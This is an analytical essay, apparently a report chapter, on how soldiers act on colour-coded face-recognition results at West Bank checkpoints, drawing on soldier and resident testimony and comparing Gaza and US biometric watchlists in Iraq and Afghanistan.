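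The soldier calls yellow "a computer bug" and then says that they never really had one. The remark suggests that this soldier would not have taken a yellow as a sign of danger. The soldier may have heard the idea from colleagues, having had no yellows to learn from. Doubting a yellow might have made little difference, because the rule was still to call the office and do what it said.

When the result was green, the soldier still had to open the gate. The soldier describes carrying out "the security check I want", telling the person to go on and pressing a button to release the turnstile. Anyone who ignored the soldier and walked ahead would get stuck. This soldier evidently either did not treat green as proof that a person was harmless or was under orders to check everyone regardless of colour. A physical search can also find things that a record check would miss, such as a knife carried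 by someone with a clean record.

For identity checks, though, the soldier does seem to have relied on green. Once the computer could recognise a regular traveller's face, it could show green before the person produced a card, which made crossing quicker "in theory". The soldier doesn't say whether they still looked at the card. If they saved time by skipping it, they gave up the simplest check against a false match for the people who cross most often.

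The only refusals the checkpoint soldier describes were of people who had no identity card, and colours played no part in them. Nothing in the testimony suggests that the soldier looked these people up by face first, although the cameras could have recognised some of them.

### What the app replaced

Before Blue Wolf, soldiers in the West Bank already depended on instructions from people who could see the records. The lieutenant told Breaking the Silence that soldiers who stopped a Palestinian called their company's operations room, which checked with the brigade, which checked with the liaison office. It took 20 to 30 minutes to find out whether someone flagged in some way could pass through Gush Etzion Junction, a busy intersection south of Bethlehem. With Blue Wolf, a soldier scanned the person's smartcard barcode, or their face if they had no smartcard, and saw at once whether they had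 any restrictions or permits.

A former soldier on the staff of Breaking the Silence described a similar procedure to Amnesty International. Soldiers called a "war room", where an operator with access to Wolf Pack told them whether to arrest a person or let them cross. Palestinians often had to wait a very long time for the answer.

The lieutenant also saw a platoon commander without a Blue Wolf stop a Palestinian man at Gush Etzion Junction. The man was walking from a supermarket there to a traffic circle, where he hoped to get a lift. The commander aimed a weapon at him and shouted at him not to move. The man tried to explain, while the commander kept the weapon on him and waited for approval to let him continue. The lieutenant says the commander had no other way of finding out whether the man could pass. There had been three attempted stabbings at the junction in the previous three months.

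This is the best evidence in the testimonies that a label can help the person a soldier has stopped. A green might have ended the encounter in seconds, though a yellow or a red might have prolonged it. But this is a single episode, and the officer the lieutenant described did not have the app. Nobody describes a soldier with the app stopping someone in the same place. The officer stopped the man because the army restricts where Palestinians may walk, and the app helps soldiers enforce that restriction.

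These accounts make it hard to measure what the colour changed. Soldiers without the app also followed answers from a database, but received them by radio or telephone. To isolate the effect of the colour, a researcher would need to compare soldiers who saw it with soldiers who received the same information by radio. Comparing them with soldiers who had no information would mostly measure the effect of having the record.

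One possible advantage of the old chain was that two or three people handled each request, and any of them could have noticed that an order looked old or that the details didn't fit. We don't know whether they ever did, and they may only have read out what was on the screen. With Blue Wolf, the soldier can get an answer without anyone else looking at the record, unless a yellow or a red leads to a call.

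The app also made it practical to check far more people. Fifty 20-minute checks, done one after another, would take almost 17 hours.

### Photographs by quota

By March 2022, according to Haaretz, commanders were telling soldiers in the West Bank to enter the details and photos of at least 50 Palestinians on every shift at a checkpoint or guard post, and to stay on duty until they had done so. Some combat soldiers protested. One argued that filling the database had become their main task, at the expense of protecting the public, and some said it went against their conscience. The commanders repeated the order. Soldiers told the paper that the order came from a competition within Central Command, which is responsible for the West Bank.

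Earlier targets varied. The first sergeant's unit went out to collect ten "matches", meaning faces paired with identities. The patrol soldier heard a deputy commander ask for at least twenty before guard duty. One former soldier told The Washington Post that the unit was expected to take at least 1,500 photographs a week, although the Post put the usual weekly total in the hundreds. Units competed for prizes such as a night off. At the Red Wolf checkpoint, the battalion held a contest to enter the most new names. The Post reported in November 2021 that the push had slowed in recent months, so the order Haaretz described either revived it or came from units where it had never slowed.

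The quotas changed whom soldiers checked. Asked how soldiers chose whom to photograph, the patrol soldier told Breaking the Silence "whoever I feel like" and said that people didn't have to look suspicious because "the point was to take photos". The first sergeant picked young men, leaving out a shop worker and an old woman sitting outside her house. When checking women, the first sergeant photographed only their identity cards. Not every unit did this, since another soldier told the Post that children tended to pose while older women often resisted.

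People stopped to fill a quota are less likely to be wanted than people stopped for a reason, so for any given rate of false matches and record errors, a larger share of the reds from quota photographs will be wrong. Soldiers under a quota also have less time for each person. If a shift lasts eight hours, a quota of 50 people means one every nine or ten minutes, while also guarding the post. Checking a doubtful yellow properly could make a soldier late going off duty, though no soldier describes cutting a check short for that reason.

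It was difficult for Palestinians to refuse to be photographed. The first sergeant never had anyone refuse and thought people understood that they couldn't. The patrol soldier describes a Palestinian facing four armed soldiers and saying he did not want to be photographed. An assertive squad commander would take the picture anyway, while a less assertive one might give in. In that case the outcome depended on the commander's personality rather than the app, and the same could be true of how a squad treats a yellow result.

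### Soldiers as the source of the match

Soldiers also helped create the matches on which later colours depended. The checkpoint soldier calls this teaching the system. At first, the checkpoint cameras photographed people but could not identify them. A soldier entered the number from the person's identity card and linked it to the photograph, either while the person was there or later. After enough of these pairings, the computer recognised the person without the card.

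A soldier pairing faces with identity numbers by hand could attach one person's number to another person's face, especially with several people near the turnstile and a contest for the most new names. The next time that second person arrived, the software would recognise the face correctly but open the wrong record, an error that falls between a false match and a record error. Comparing the person's face with the stored picture would not expose the mistake, but checking the name on their identity card would. Such mistakes would be most likely to go unnoticed if soldiers stopped asking for the card once the computer showed green. The testimonies contain no example, and without an audit of the pairings nobody outside the army can know how common these mistakes are.

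The first sergeant told soldiers that the photographs would make it easier for Palestinians to pass through checkpoints, but told Breaking the Silence that these were "lies" and that the army wanted people in its system for control. Before an arrest, the unit typed the wanted man's name and identity number into Blue Wolf to see his face. A man who had never passed a camera had no photograph in the system, which made him harder to find.

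In those arrests, the decision to arrest came before the soldiers used the app. They already had a name and an order, and used the picture to find the right man. This is a narrower use than acting on a red result in a random street check, and the soldiers would have better grounds for believing that he was wanted. They could still arrest a lookalike, and they could not tell from the photograph if the order was out of date.

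### After October 2023

No soldier's testimony about the colours from after October 2023 appears to be public. *The Tools*, a guide to surveillance from the Association for Civil Rights in Israel, includes material from 2024, but its account of Blue Wolf still relies on the Post's investigation, Amnesty's report and other sources from 2021 to 2023. The meanings in the table may therefore be out of date, particularly since the patrol soldier used an early version.

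The army seems to have kept using the systems. *Occupied West Bank Palestinians 'exhausted' by intense Israeli surveillance*, an AFP report published by TRT World during the Gaza war, describes soldiers in Hebron using Blue Wolf on their phones and Red Wolf at checkpoints. *Israel uploaded 3.5 million photos to Amazon for facial recognition*, a UA.News summary of reporting by the Guardian, describes an army unit that holds millions of photographs taken for Palestinian identity documents. People familiar with the unit said that facial recognition programs, including Blue Wolf, regularly used the photographs. The army declined to comment.

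If that is right, Blue Wolf can now recognise many people whom no patrol has ever photographed. Soldiers should then see a colour for more of the people they stop, including some whose only stored picture is an old identity photograph.

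## What Hebron residents, field researchers and the army's defenders report

Palestinians whom soldiers scan do not normally see the result. They know how long the soldier kept them and what the soldier said, but they usually have to guess which colour came up and whether it affected the soldier's decision. Their accounts are therefore better evidence of what happens during a stop than of the soldier's reasons.

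### The two main studies

For *Automated Apartheid*, Amnesty International interviewed 21 people in May and June 2022, seven in Hebron and 14 in East Jerusalem, and spoke to some again later. The Palestinians it interviewed were families, activists, students and experts who lived with surveillance every day, so their answers can't show how common an experience is. The researchers also watched Checkpoint 56, the main crossing between the Palestinian-run part of Hebron and H2, the part under full Israeli control, and counted at least 24 cameras on the outside. They had no access to the software and could not say for certain which companies supplied it.

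Amnesty relied on testimony from Breaking the Silence for its account of what happens on the soldier's side. It says two soldiers unconnected with the checkpoint soldier independently confirmed how Red Wolf works. Amnesty decided at the start not to approach Israeli officials, citing the risk of leaks and the safety of its staff, and wrote to the state only shortly before publication. It was already campaigning for a worldwide ban on this use of face recognition.

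Goodfriend did 24 months of fieldwork in Tel Aviv, Jerusalem, Hebron and Ramallah. The article on Hebron draws on interviews from 2021 and 2022 with residents and a retired general, and on soldiers' published testimony. It quotes a few people at length, showing in detail how they live with the cameras, but gives no numbers for stops or detentions.

The two studies are less independent than they look, because both draw on the same small group of activists. Issa Amro, who co-founded the Hebron group Youth Against Settlements, guided Goodfriend around the city and introduced Goodfriend to one of the two women whose stories fill much of the article. Amro had also worked with Breaking the Silence and The Washington Post to publicise Blue Wolf, and foreign reporters quote him on the subject more often than any other Hebron resident. An unnamed member of the group gave Amnesty its most direct evidence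 about soldiers' behaviour.

### What changed after a scan

That activist told Amnesty in February 2023 that soldiers scan people's faces with a phone and "suddenly their behaviour towards us changes, because they see all the information". The account is first-hand but describes a pattern rather than a particular stop. The activist's dating of the change is also uncertain. Amnesty prints the remark twice, dating the phones to 2021 in one place and 2022 in the other, while soldiers describe using Blue Wolf in Hebron in 2020.

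Amnesty also reports another case, apparently a first-hand account from the same activist. On 11 June 2022 a soldier approached a tour group of foreign and local sympathisers and at first talked with them. The soldier then scanned the guide's face, detained the guide in plastic handcuffs, led the guide into an abandoned house and threatened to kill the guide.

Here the same soldier treated the same person differently before and after a scan, within a few minutes. No other resident's account comes as close to a before-and-after comparison. But it is unclear whether the phone showed red or only a name that the soldier had heard from colleagues or settlers. The soldier may also have scanned the guide because the decision to end the tour had already been made. A red result could explain the detention, but none of the instructions that soldiers describe would explain the abandoned house or the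 threat.

Amro's experience suggests that a red rating does not always lead to arrest. According to TRT World, Amro says soldiers know "before I approach the checkpoint that I'm 'red' in the system", yet Amro still crosses checkpoints. Michigan Public's *Israeli settlers are guarding the West Bank. Palestinians say it's worsening violence* (2024) describes Amro arriving late for a meeting after a humiliating 30 minutes at a checkpoint, where a soldier ordered a full search and made the activist stand in the mud without shoes, but did not make an arrest.

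If Amro really is rated red, then either soldiers regularly override the label or red is a security rating that doesn't require an arrest. Amro may also have guessed the colour from how soldiers behave. Amro is so well known in Hebron that a soldier could recognise the activist without a screen, so this case is poor evidence of how much the label itself affects soldiers' decisions.

### "Not in the database"

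Eyad, who had lived in H2 for 13 years, told Amnesty that soldiers can stop residents on their way home by saying that "your name is not in the database as simple as that". Eyad described what soldiers "can tell you" and gave no date, so it isn't clear whether this happened to Eyad or to neighbours.

The database may be a list of registered residents rather than a database of faces. In 2015 the army closed most of H2 to Palestinians who were not registered as permanent residents. B'Tselem (2018), the Israeli human rights organisation, said the Tel Rumeida neighbourhood was closed to all Palestinians except its residents and that the army sometimes shut checkpoints without notice or a specific reason. A soldier in those years could have told a resident "you're not registered" after reading a printed list. Without counts of refusals from before and after the cameras were installed, nobody can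 say whether face recognition made refusals more frequent.

Face registration gave the army another reason to turn people away. Residents and aid workers told Amnesty that in 2019 soldiers summoned people to Checkpoint 56 to have their pictures taken, and that those who refused lost access to their homes. If so, a soldier who turned away someone missing from the system could have been enforcing the army's penalty for refusing to be photographed.

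Amnesty gives inconsistent accounts of what happens to people whom Red Wolf cannot identify. In its study, it writes that the system "may" deny them entry. In the accompanying press release, *Israel using previously-unreported facial recognition system to 'automate apartheid' against Palestinians*, it writes that they "will be denied passage". The checkpoint soldier, by contrast, told Breaking the Silence that failure to identify someone led to a phone call.

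The soldier's version fits better with how soldiers taught the system, which was by pairing the faces of people who crossed regularly with their identity numbers. These people must have been crossing before the system could recognise them, presumably because their cards came up green. If soldiers had refused everyone the system did not recognise, they would have had few regulars to teach it.

Amnesty's firmer wording could still be right for a later period. The soldier's testimony dates from 2020 and Amnesty's visits from 2022, and commanders may have tightened the rule once most residents were in the system. In Amnesty's own campaign video, part of which Democracy Now! broadcast, the narrator imagines an unregistered villager visiting Hebron, and a yellow light appears on the guard's screen, which matches the soldier's account of what yellow means.

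### Leniency, and waiting for the computer

Ahmed and Hamad, two residents who used Checkpoint 56 themselves, told Amnesty that people used to get through because soldiers were bored, half recognised them or felt lenient. Residents said they now never know whether they will be dealing with a person or with the technology. Amnesty paraphrases Ahmed and Hamad, and gives no example of a soldier who wanted to let somebody through but felt unable to.

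Both residents are describing overrides, though neither uses the word. A soldier who waves a familiar neighbour through without a check is using personal knowledge in place of the official record. The colour makes that harder in at least two ways. The soldier would have to disobey an explicit instruction, and the computer may log the result, which would make leniency riskier. The residents can't tell which of these matters, or whether stricter orders arrived at the same time as the cameras.

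This leniency was also unreliable, because it favoured people whom the soldiers knew or liked and could disappear when a new battalion took over. Safaa, another resident of Tel Rumeida, told Amnesty that soldiers now know who she is and "don't ask me for anything", and Hamad had also crossed without showing papers. A resident with a clean record may be better off with a green code that reliably lets them through than depending on a soldier's mood.

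The checkpoint soldier left open whether soldiers still look at the card once the screen is green. These two first-hand accounts indicate that, at least some of the time, they do not. The crossing is quicker, but the soldier skips the simplest check against a wrong match.

In a May 2023 New York Times story carried by The Seattle Times, Amro said the army had become so dependent on the automated systems that crossings stop when the systems break down. If that is accurate, soldiers do not fall back on their own judgement during a failure, even for people they see every day. They may have orders to admit nobody without a check, or the turnstile may not open without the computer. Either would make the soldier's trust in the label largely irrelevant. An observer who recorded whom soldiers let through during several such failures would learn more about the label's influence than interviews have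 shown so far.

### A girl held for five hours and an old arrest

Goodfriend heard about the most serious error in these accounts second-hand. Amro said that Blue Wolf had identified a 13-year-old girl as a security threat on her way home from school and that the army had held her for five hours. Goodfriend gives no other source, and the story does not include the girl's own account, the colour on the screen or the reason for her release.

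Amro thought the case was a false match. It could also have been a record error, such as a relative's details filed under her name, or a correct match to a flag that someone had placed on her. Or soldiers may have detained her for refusing to be photographed, the reported reason they held children for hours in Amro's other stories. In that case the label would not have caused the detention.

If Amro's account is accurate, it would be strong evidence that soldiers defer to a label. They could see that she was a schoolchild, which should have made them doubt that she was a threat, and calling a superior should have taken minutes. Five hours would suggest that someone above them also accepted the result or that nobody felt entitled to cancel it.

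Adel, a rights defender from East Jerusalem who used a pseudonym, told the news agency AFP that "many pages of data appeared on the tablet" at a checkpoint. Adel said the soldiers brought up an arrest from several years earlier, although a court had since cleared Adel. TRT World published the account.

The arrest had taken place, so the entry was accurate, but the acquittal seems to have been missing, or the soldiers had overlooked it among the many pages. Adel mentions no colour and doesn't say that the soldiers detained anyone. But the case shows that some soldiers see much more than a colour, since a soldier who sees only green would have had no reason to mention the arrest. It also shows that more information does not protect a traveller if it is out of date.

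### The case for biometric checks

Dany Tirza, a retired Israeli general who planned the route of the West Bank separation barrier, gave Goodfriend the fullest defence of these systems in February 2022. During and after the second intifada, the Palestinian uprising of 2000 to 2005, the army treated any young man as a possible attacker, especially if he was single and from a refugee camp. Soldiers strip-searched such men at checkpoints, questioned them in the street and detained them without warrants. Tirza said this failed because attackers who did not fit the profile got through, and that biometrics would let the army "find the right people, and leave everyone else alone".

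The argument has force, because a record about one person should be a better guide than age and marital status. At the invented gate with 2,000 crossings a day, the system produces about three reds. Only one is correct, but acting on all three would still spare almost everyone a search. If 300 of the people crossing fit the old profile, searching them all would mean 100 times as many stops and would still miss a wanted woman or a wanted man of 40.

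That benefit appears only if soldiers leave alone the people marked green. The checkpoint soldier carried out a security check on them anyway, and soldiers with a photograph quota stopped people who did not look suspicious at all. The system also does little against the attackers who, according to Tirza, made the change necessary, because people who act alone and are unknown to the security services have nothing in their records to turn the screen red.

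Tirza has a commercial interest in the argument, as the founder of a biometric surveillance company that markets body cameras with face recognition to police forces and armies. When Goodfriend asked for specific examples of how the technology had improved Israeli security, the general answered in broad terms.

Shorter waits are the best-supported benefit, although most of the evidence comes from the crossings into Israel. In WLRN's *Face Recognition Lets Palestinians Cross Israeli Checkposts Fast, But Raises Concerns*, Estrin found workers getting through more quickly in 2019, after an upgrade that cost tens of millions of dollars. The upgrade at Qalandiya also added lanes, which may account for part of the improvement, and its gates do only the simpler one-to-one check. In Hebron, the evidence comes from soldiers who remember 20-minute telephone checks and residents like Safaa who no longer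 have to take out their papers.

The danger to Israelis is real. In *Israel expands use of facial recognition tools in West Bank* (Levy, 2021), the military describes Blue Wolf as a further step in its war on terror. FDD's *Israel Dismantles Large Hamas Network in Hebron* (2025) reports that the Shin Bet announced in June 2025 that it had arrested more than 60 suspects in the city and seized 22 firearms and 11 grenades. Once an investigation has named such suspects, a checkpoint that recognises faces could help to catch those still at large. To show that it does, the army would have to report how many wanted people it arrested after a red code and how many of them were planning attacks. No such public count appears to exist, and the checkpoint soldier never saw a red code.

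On 23 October 2026, two gunmen from Hebron killed two soldiers who were checking cars at a temporary checkpoint near the city, as The Times of Israel's *2 soldiers killed in West Bank shooting* (2026) reports. The army's first inquiry found that the men had meant to attack civilians on a highway and opened fire when they realised they could not reach it. The checkpoint may therefore have saved lives by being there, but the soldiers had no chance to scan the gunmen, who left their car in a side street and started shooting from behind buildings. The inquiry also found no specific warning of the attack.

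Goodfriend correctly argues that the technology did not stop a series of deadly attacks inside Israel in the spring of 2022, but we can't tell from the attacks that succeeded how many others the army prevented. Some Israelis also value the cameras because they feel safer with them. Shai Cohen, a 23-year-old settler in Hebron, told AFP that they "very [much] help us" to feel safe. Cohen was speaking about surveillance cameras across the city, and the colour codes soldiers see at checkpoints might contribute little to that feeling.

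### More data, more stops

Goodfriend's main reply to Tirza is that before the army could leave anyone alone, it had to build the database, which meant stopping people. Amro, an activist, says soldiers regularly stopped his friends and family to photograph them. Another resident, Amahl, told Goodfriend that "now checkpoints are everywhere" and that when her children were late from school, she worried that soldiers had stopped, photographed and arrested them. She does not report that this happened.

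The disagreement is partly about what to measure. Tirza's side looks at the length of each check and Goodfriend's at the number of checks, so both could be right about what they have measured. To use invented figures, fifty five-minute stops take as much of residents' time as ten 25-minute stops, but they involve five times as many encounters with armed soldiers.

A defender could argue that the extra stops would decline once most residents were in the database, but Goodfriend rejects the idea that they were a temporary problem. Her best evidence is that after the army put cameras on the roof of a woman called Samira in early 2021, soldiers kept walking through her house to restart and repair them. Samira said they had come in before, "but only every so often". Once, when nobody was home, they broke the door off its hinges. Her first-hand account undermines the promise of less friction, although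 the cameras would have needed repairs even if soldiers never saw a coloured label.

Tirza also told Goodfriend that automatic systems reduce anger by identifying people "without them knowing". Residents in both studies knew about the cameras, and several were more afraid because they did not know what the cameras could do. Some of Amahl's neighbours believed the army could see through walls.

In the later *Algorithmic Dispossession* (2024), Goodfriend argues more broadly that new technologies drove up arrests, displacement and death among Palestinians. Testing this claim for Hebron's checkpoints would require records of stops and detentions from before and after Blue Wolf was introduced, preferably compared with records from a similar town that received the app later. Even then, a rise in arrests after 2021 could have come from the wave of attacks and army raids in 2022, the war that began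 in October 2023 or a change in orders. Researchers cannot separate those causes by interviewing a few people in H2.

### Hebron in 2025 and 2026

Recent reporting from the Hebron area is mostly about closed roads and long waits. In July 2025 a resident told Raya Y., who was reporting for the monitoring group MachsomWatch, that checkpoint delays lasted hours and that soldiers did not always let people through in the end (*South Hebron Hills*, 2025). The United Nations counted 925 checkpoints, gates and other obstacles in the West Bank at the end of 2025.

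Mohammed AlBaw lives in Halhul, just outside Hebron, and works less than 14 miles away. In The World's *Palestinians in the West Bank struggle to get around more and more* (2026), he checks a phone app where travellers mark checkpoints green if open and red if closed. On the day of the interview, every way into Halhul was red. A closed gate stops even people whom Blue Wolf would show as green, so the colour on a soldier's screen may matter less to a commuter like AlBaw than it did in 2022. The army told The World that it sets up "dynamic checkpoints" based on its assessment of the situation.

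After the October 2026 attack the army closed roads throughout Hebron, demolished homes and forced hundreds of people out of a neighbourhood, according to NPR's *Israeli PM pledges massive military operation after West Bank checkpoint attack* (2026). Danny Citrinowicz of Israel's Institute for National Security Studies called the evictions collective punishment and urged the government to distinguish attackers from people who want to live in peace. Tirza had promised that biometrics would make much the same distinction, but a government that can single people out can still decide to punish a whole neighbourhood.

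It is hard to observe directly how soldiers use the colours. In *Welcome to Checkpoint 160*, Hindley (2025) describes standing a few yards down the road from a Hebron checkpoint at the start and end of the school day in 2022 and 2023. From there an observer can time a delay but can hardly read a soldier's screen. Going closer with a camera is risky. Israel National News' *Three foreign activists to be deported after filming IDF soldiers in Hevron* reports that Israel ordered the deportation of three foreigners after a soldier caught them filming at another Hebron checkpoint.

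## Checkpoint identification in Gaza, Afghanistan, Iraq and Xinjiang

The Israeli army has used face recognition at checkpoints in Gaza since late 2023, and people flagged there could be detained for days. American forces in Iraq and Afghanistan and Chinese police in Xinjiang also ran identification systems. Accounts of these systems mostly describe flags, numbered tiers and lists of names, and rarely colours. But the American manuals and Chinese bulletins contain written instructions for acting on a label, while the Israeli army has published nothing similar for Blue Wolf or Red Wolf.

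### Gaza

After Israeli ground forces entered Gaza in October 2023, soldiers routinely photographed displaced Palestinians passing through army checkpoints. Hürriyet Daily News' *Israeli army uploads Palestinian photos to Amazon for facial recognition* (2026) reports that software compared the pictures with military databases to flag suspected militants. The databases included Palestinians' identity-card photographs, taken at age 16, according to La Notizia's *Riconoscimento facciale a Gaza, la rivelazione del Guardian*. Soldiers called these checkpoints "Nakaz", Hebrew for drainage.

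The New York Times revealed the programme in March 2024. The Intercept's (2024) summary says the army was using a tool from the Israeli contractor Corsight and the consumer app Google Photos. An Israeli official told the Times that Google Photos worked better than any alternative and helped the army draw up a "hit list" of alleged Hamas fighters from the 7 October attack. The Intercept writes that the search for Hamas members "caught up" thousands of Gaza residents, a phrase that could include people whom soldiers scanned and let go.

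The best-known detainee is the poet Mosab Abu Toha. On 19 November 2023, soldiers called him by name on Gaza's central road as he carried his three-year-old son and tried to reach Egypt with his family. He told the Times that they handcuffed and blindfolded him, then beat and interrogated him for two days. Before his release, soldiers told him it had been a "mistake", according to Engadget's *Israel’s military reportedly used Google Photos to identify civilians in Gaza*. Abu Toha says he has no connection to Hamas. He learned of the technology only when he overheard somebody mention it in detention.

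The soldiers called him by his own name, although press reports present his case as a failure of face recognition. A false match would have given them another man's name. If the software supplied the name, it had identified him correctly and the mistake was a record error, meaning that someone had wrongly listed him as a suspect or a rule had flagged him for something harmless. The soldiers may also have picked him out for a reason unrelated to software. The army has not clarified this. It told the Times that it tried to limit harm to uninvolved people and could not discuss its operational capabilities.

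Automation bias could explain why soldiers took Abu Toha out of the crowd at the checkpoint, but it is a poor explanation for the two days of detention that followed. The interrogators had time to check who he was, and he was already a published poet. A flag might have justified holding him briefly, but not for two days, and nothing justified beating him.

An Israeli officer told the Times in 2024 that the technology had sometimes wrongly flagged civilians as wanted Hamas militants. According to The Times of Israel's *IDF uploaded millions of photos of Palestinians*, a second Times report, from April 2025, found that the systems sometimes had trouble with obscured faces and that soldiers arrested and interrogated civilians as a result. Neither report gives the number of errors, so we can't calculate how often a flag was right.

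Poor images mostly cause missed matches. If obscured faces led to wrongful arrests, the army may have set a low match threshold, or its officers may have accepted the most similar face on a list even when the similarity score was low. The army had a reason to do either in late 2023, when it was looking for hostages as well as the men who had taken them.

Google told reporters that Google Photos "does not provide identities for unknown people in photographs". That may be true, but it doesn't rule out the use the officers described. The app groups similar faces, so anyone who has already named some of the pictures can look up the name when a new face is added to a group. The army would have supplied the names and used the app to compare faces.

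Less is known about later uses in Gaza. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Orchestration of Palestinian Life and Death*, Fathallah (2025) writes that a contractor of the Gaza Humanitarian Foundation, an aid body backed by Israel and the United States, confirmed in July 2025 that its food distribution sites had face recognition cameras. Fathallah doesn't describe what guards did when a camera recognised someone.

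### The photographs sent to Amazon

On 16 November 2026 the Guardian reported that an Israeli army department called Rolling Stone had moved 3.5 million photographs to an Amazon data centre near Tel Aviv. The department had told Amazon in early 2024 that it wanted to analyse the photographs with Rekognition, Amazon's image analysis service. Rolling Stone is also the name of the army's central database on Palestinians. The database covers family details, property, work permits, criminal records and checkpoint crossings, according to Arab News' *Millions of Palestinians’ photos uploaded by Israel to Amazon facial recognition platform*.

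The Guardian could not establish that the 3.5 million photographs came from checkpoints. But a military source familiar with face recognition at the Gaza checkpoints said that the army chose Amazon because of the "very large scale" of the images collected there. That makes a connection likely but doesn't prove that the 3.5 million photographs included checkpoint images. A small group of soldiers also worked at Amazon's Tel Aviv offices in early 2024 on improving face recognition for Gaza. 444's *Guardian* (2026), a Hungarian summary of the investigation, notes that it is unclear whether the army ever used the results.

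No one has shown that Rekognition determined a particular detention. This upload can't have led to Abu Toha's, because soldiers detained him in November 2023 and the photographs went to Amazon in the following months. The Times linked his detention to Corsight and Google Photos.

Outsiders cannot check the documents. ynet's *יוצרי הסרט נז"א* (2026) points out that the Guardian did not show them in its article, and that its two reporters, Yuval Abraham and Harry Davies, had both worked on NAZA, a documentary about the use of AI in the Gaza war. The article also told readers when they could watch the film. The reporters therefore had an interest in the story, but Amazon and the army did not deny the upload in their replies. Amazon Web Services said it had no "visibility" into what customers do in its cloud and that the soldiers' visits were routine customer meetings. The army said it "does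 not intend to comment on engagements or services related to operational needs".

Amazon banned the police from using Rekognition in June 2020 and extended the ban in May 2021 until further notice, as La Notizia notes. But under Project Nimbus, the 2021 cloud contract between Israel, Google and Amazon, the companies may not restrict or suspend the Israeli military's use of their services, even if that use breaks their terms. Amazon may therefore have been unable to do much about a misuse of Rekognition in Gaza, even if it had known of one.

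The size of the archive would matter if the army searched it to identify strangers. Suppose that it compared each new face with all 3.5 million pictures, at a threshold where one pair of strangers in a million matches. By the formula for database size, the chance that a person who is not in the archive would still match somebody is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^3,500,000 = about 97%.

To bring this down to 1 in 2,000, the army would need a threshold that only one in seven billion pairs of strangers would reach. The formula doesn't hold for every algorithm, and the army may have used the archive in another way, for example by searching for a few wanted faces among millions of pictures of passers-by. The Guardian's findings don't show how the army used the archive or what threshold it chose.

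### What an alert told American soldiers

The US Army began collecting biometric data in Kosovo in the 1990s, to keep track of local employees, and expanded the practice in Iraq and Afghanistan. Soldiers carried handheld scanners that took fingerprints and photographed irises and faces. In Iraq they received the devices without a comprehensive plan for managing the data, according to the Army's own manual for intelligence staff, *Biometrics-Enabled Intelligence* (2015). In Afghanistan the programme began in earnest in 2006. The Pentagon reportedly aimed at first to enrol 80% of the population, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, though nobody knows whether it succeeded.

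A scanner could show a banner reading "match" or "no match". It held only part of the biometrically enabled watchlist, a list of people the army wanted to find, because the full list was too large for the device. Each entry placed the person in one of six tiers, each with an instruction. The Air Land Sea Application Center's *Biometrics* (2014), a manual for all the American armed services, gives the instructions in both the main text and a checklist for soldiers, and the two versions sometimes differ.

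| Tier | 2014 manual, main text | 2014 manual, checklist | 2015 manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detain | Detain | Detain if encountered |
| 2 | Question; contact higher authority | Question | Question or detain |
| 3 | Assess | Further consideration | Assess; prepare a tracking report |
| 4 | Do not hire, admit to base or accept for police or military training | No hire | Do not hire, admit or train |
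| 5 | Deny base access | Deny base access | Deny base access |
| 6 | Track movement; contact higher authority | No action required | Track without hindering movement |

The difference matters most for tier 6. A soldier following the main text would keep the person waiting while somebody made a call, but one following the checklist would let the person go at once. Israeli soldiers gave conflicting accounts of what yellow meant, and the American manual shows that written instructions can conflict too.

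Only the first two tiers could lead directly to detention. For tier 1, the 2015 manual describes no choice for the soldier, but a headquarters had to vet every name before it went on the list. For tier 2, the commander on the scene had to ask the unit's intelligence staff why the person was in that tier, then decide whether to question or detain the person.

The tier 2 procedure addressed a weakness of a bare label, which does not show why a person is listed. A commander who hears that a man is listed because his fingerprints were on a bomb will act differently from one who hears that a local officer wanted to talk to him last year. Requesting a reason also brought in a second person, as the Israeli army's telephone checks did before Blue Wolf. The commander's choice was still narrow because both options meant stopping the person, though questioning could end in release.

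A military policewoman who served in Afghanistan's Khost province said her unit pulled people aside at random at checkpoints and scanned them. If the scanner gave an alert, soldiers could call higher command to find out the person's level and whether to detain them. She did not mention going against command's answer.

Both manuals are evidence of what commanders wanted, but they don't show whether patrols called the intelligence staff about every tier 2 match or simply detained the person. The U.S. Army also describes the tiers as examples that commanders could change, and the actions as recommendations that had to fit a unit's rules of engagement, though a soldier who ignored a tier 1 alert might still have had to justify that decision.

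### Getting onto the American list, and off it

The American scanners probably produced fewer false matches than face recognition alone, because soldiers also collected fingerprints and iris scans. The Air Land Sea Application Center warned that a face alone could not reliably identify someone. When two or three biometrics matched the same person, most of the remaining wrong alerts would come from errors in the records.

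Some of the criteria for the list were very broad. Tier 4 included everyone whom multinational forces had detained "at any time, for any reason". If soldiers arrested a farmer by mistake and released him the next day, his Tier 4 label would still bar him from jobs on American bases and from police training. Checking his fingerprints would not reveal the mistake, because the entry would correctly record that he had been detained. A later soldier might also take the label as a sign that he was dangerous.

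Tier 6 covered people who had been, in the manual's words, "in the wrong place at the wrong time", such as someone soldiers had enrolled near the site of a roadside bomb. The army told soldiers to track them "without negative bias", which is sensible but hard to do with a watchlist alert on the screen. Studies of automation bias suggest that soldiers would treat anyone with an alert as more suspicious. An experiment could test this by showing soldiers the same traveller with and without a tier 6 alert.

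Soldiers at a checkpoint could not correct the master list. The National Ground Intelligence Center, an army intelligence body in Virginia, manages it, according to Biometric Update's *Biometrics play significant role in new US Army intelligence doctrine*. Units were supposed to load the latest version onto their scanners daily, or at least weekly. A person whom analysts cleared on Monday could still set off an alert on Saturday, even if the unit had updated its scanners on schedule.

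By 2015 the Defense Department was changing the content of its alerts, though commands in the field kept the tiers. The Department's master list used 47 categories and 71 subcategories, such as former detainee or suspected insurgent facilitator, and gave no recommended action because rules of engagement differed too much between regions. When an alert gives only a category, the soldier has to decide what to do, and it is harder to blame the screen for the decision. But some of the category alerts were vague. In one, soldiers read that there were "indicators" that a person "could have previously been involved" in insurgent or terrorist activity, which could describe a bomb maker or just a relative of one.

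Two supporters of the programme, Pendall and Sieg (2014), wrote in a US military journal that arrests and warrants were up in eastern Afghanistan and that biometrics had made it harder for insurgents to lead and operate. The U.S. Army likewise credits biometrics with linking enemy activity to fighters who had been hiding among civilians. This is plausible, particularly where a fingerprint on a bomb led to a named person. But correct and incorrect alerts would both increase arrests, so to judge the watchlist we would also need to know how many of those arrested were the right people.

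The records can also remain after the army that made them has left. The Intercept reported that the Taliban seized some of the American scanners when they took over Afghanistan in 2021. Welton Chang, a former army intelligence officer, told the outlet that nobody seemed to have thought about what would happen if the system fell into the wrong hands. The Taliban could treat someone as an enemy because an entry identified them as a trusted employee of the Americans.

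### Xinjiang

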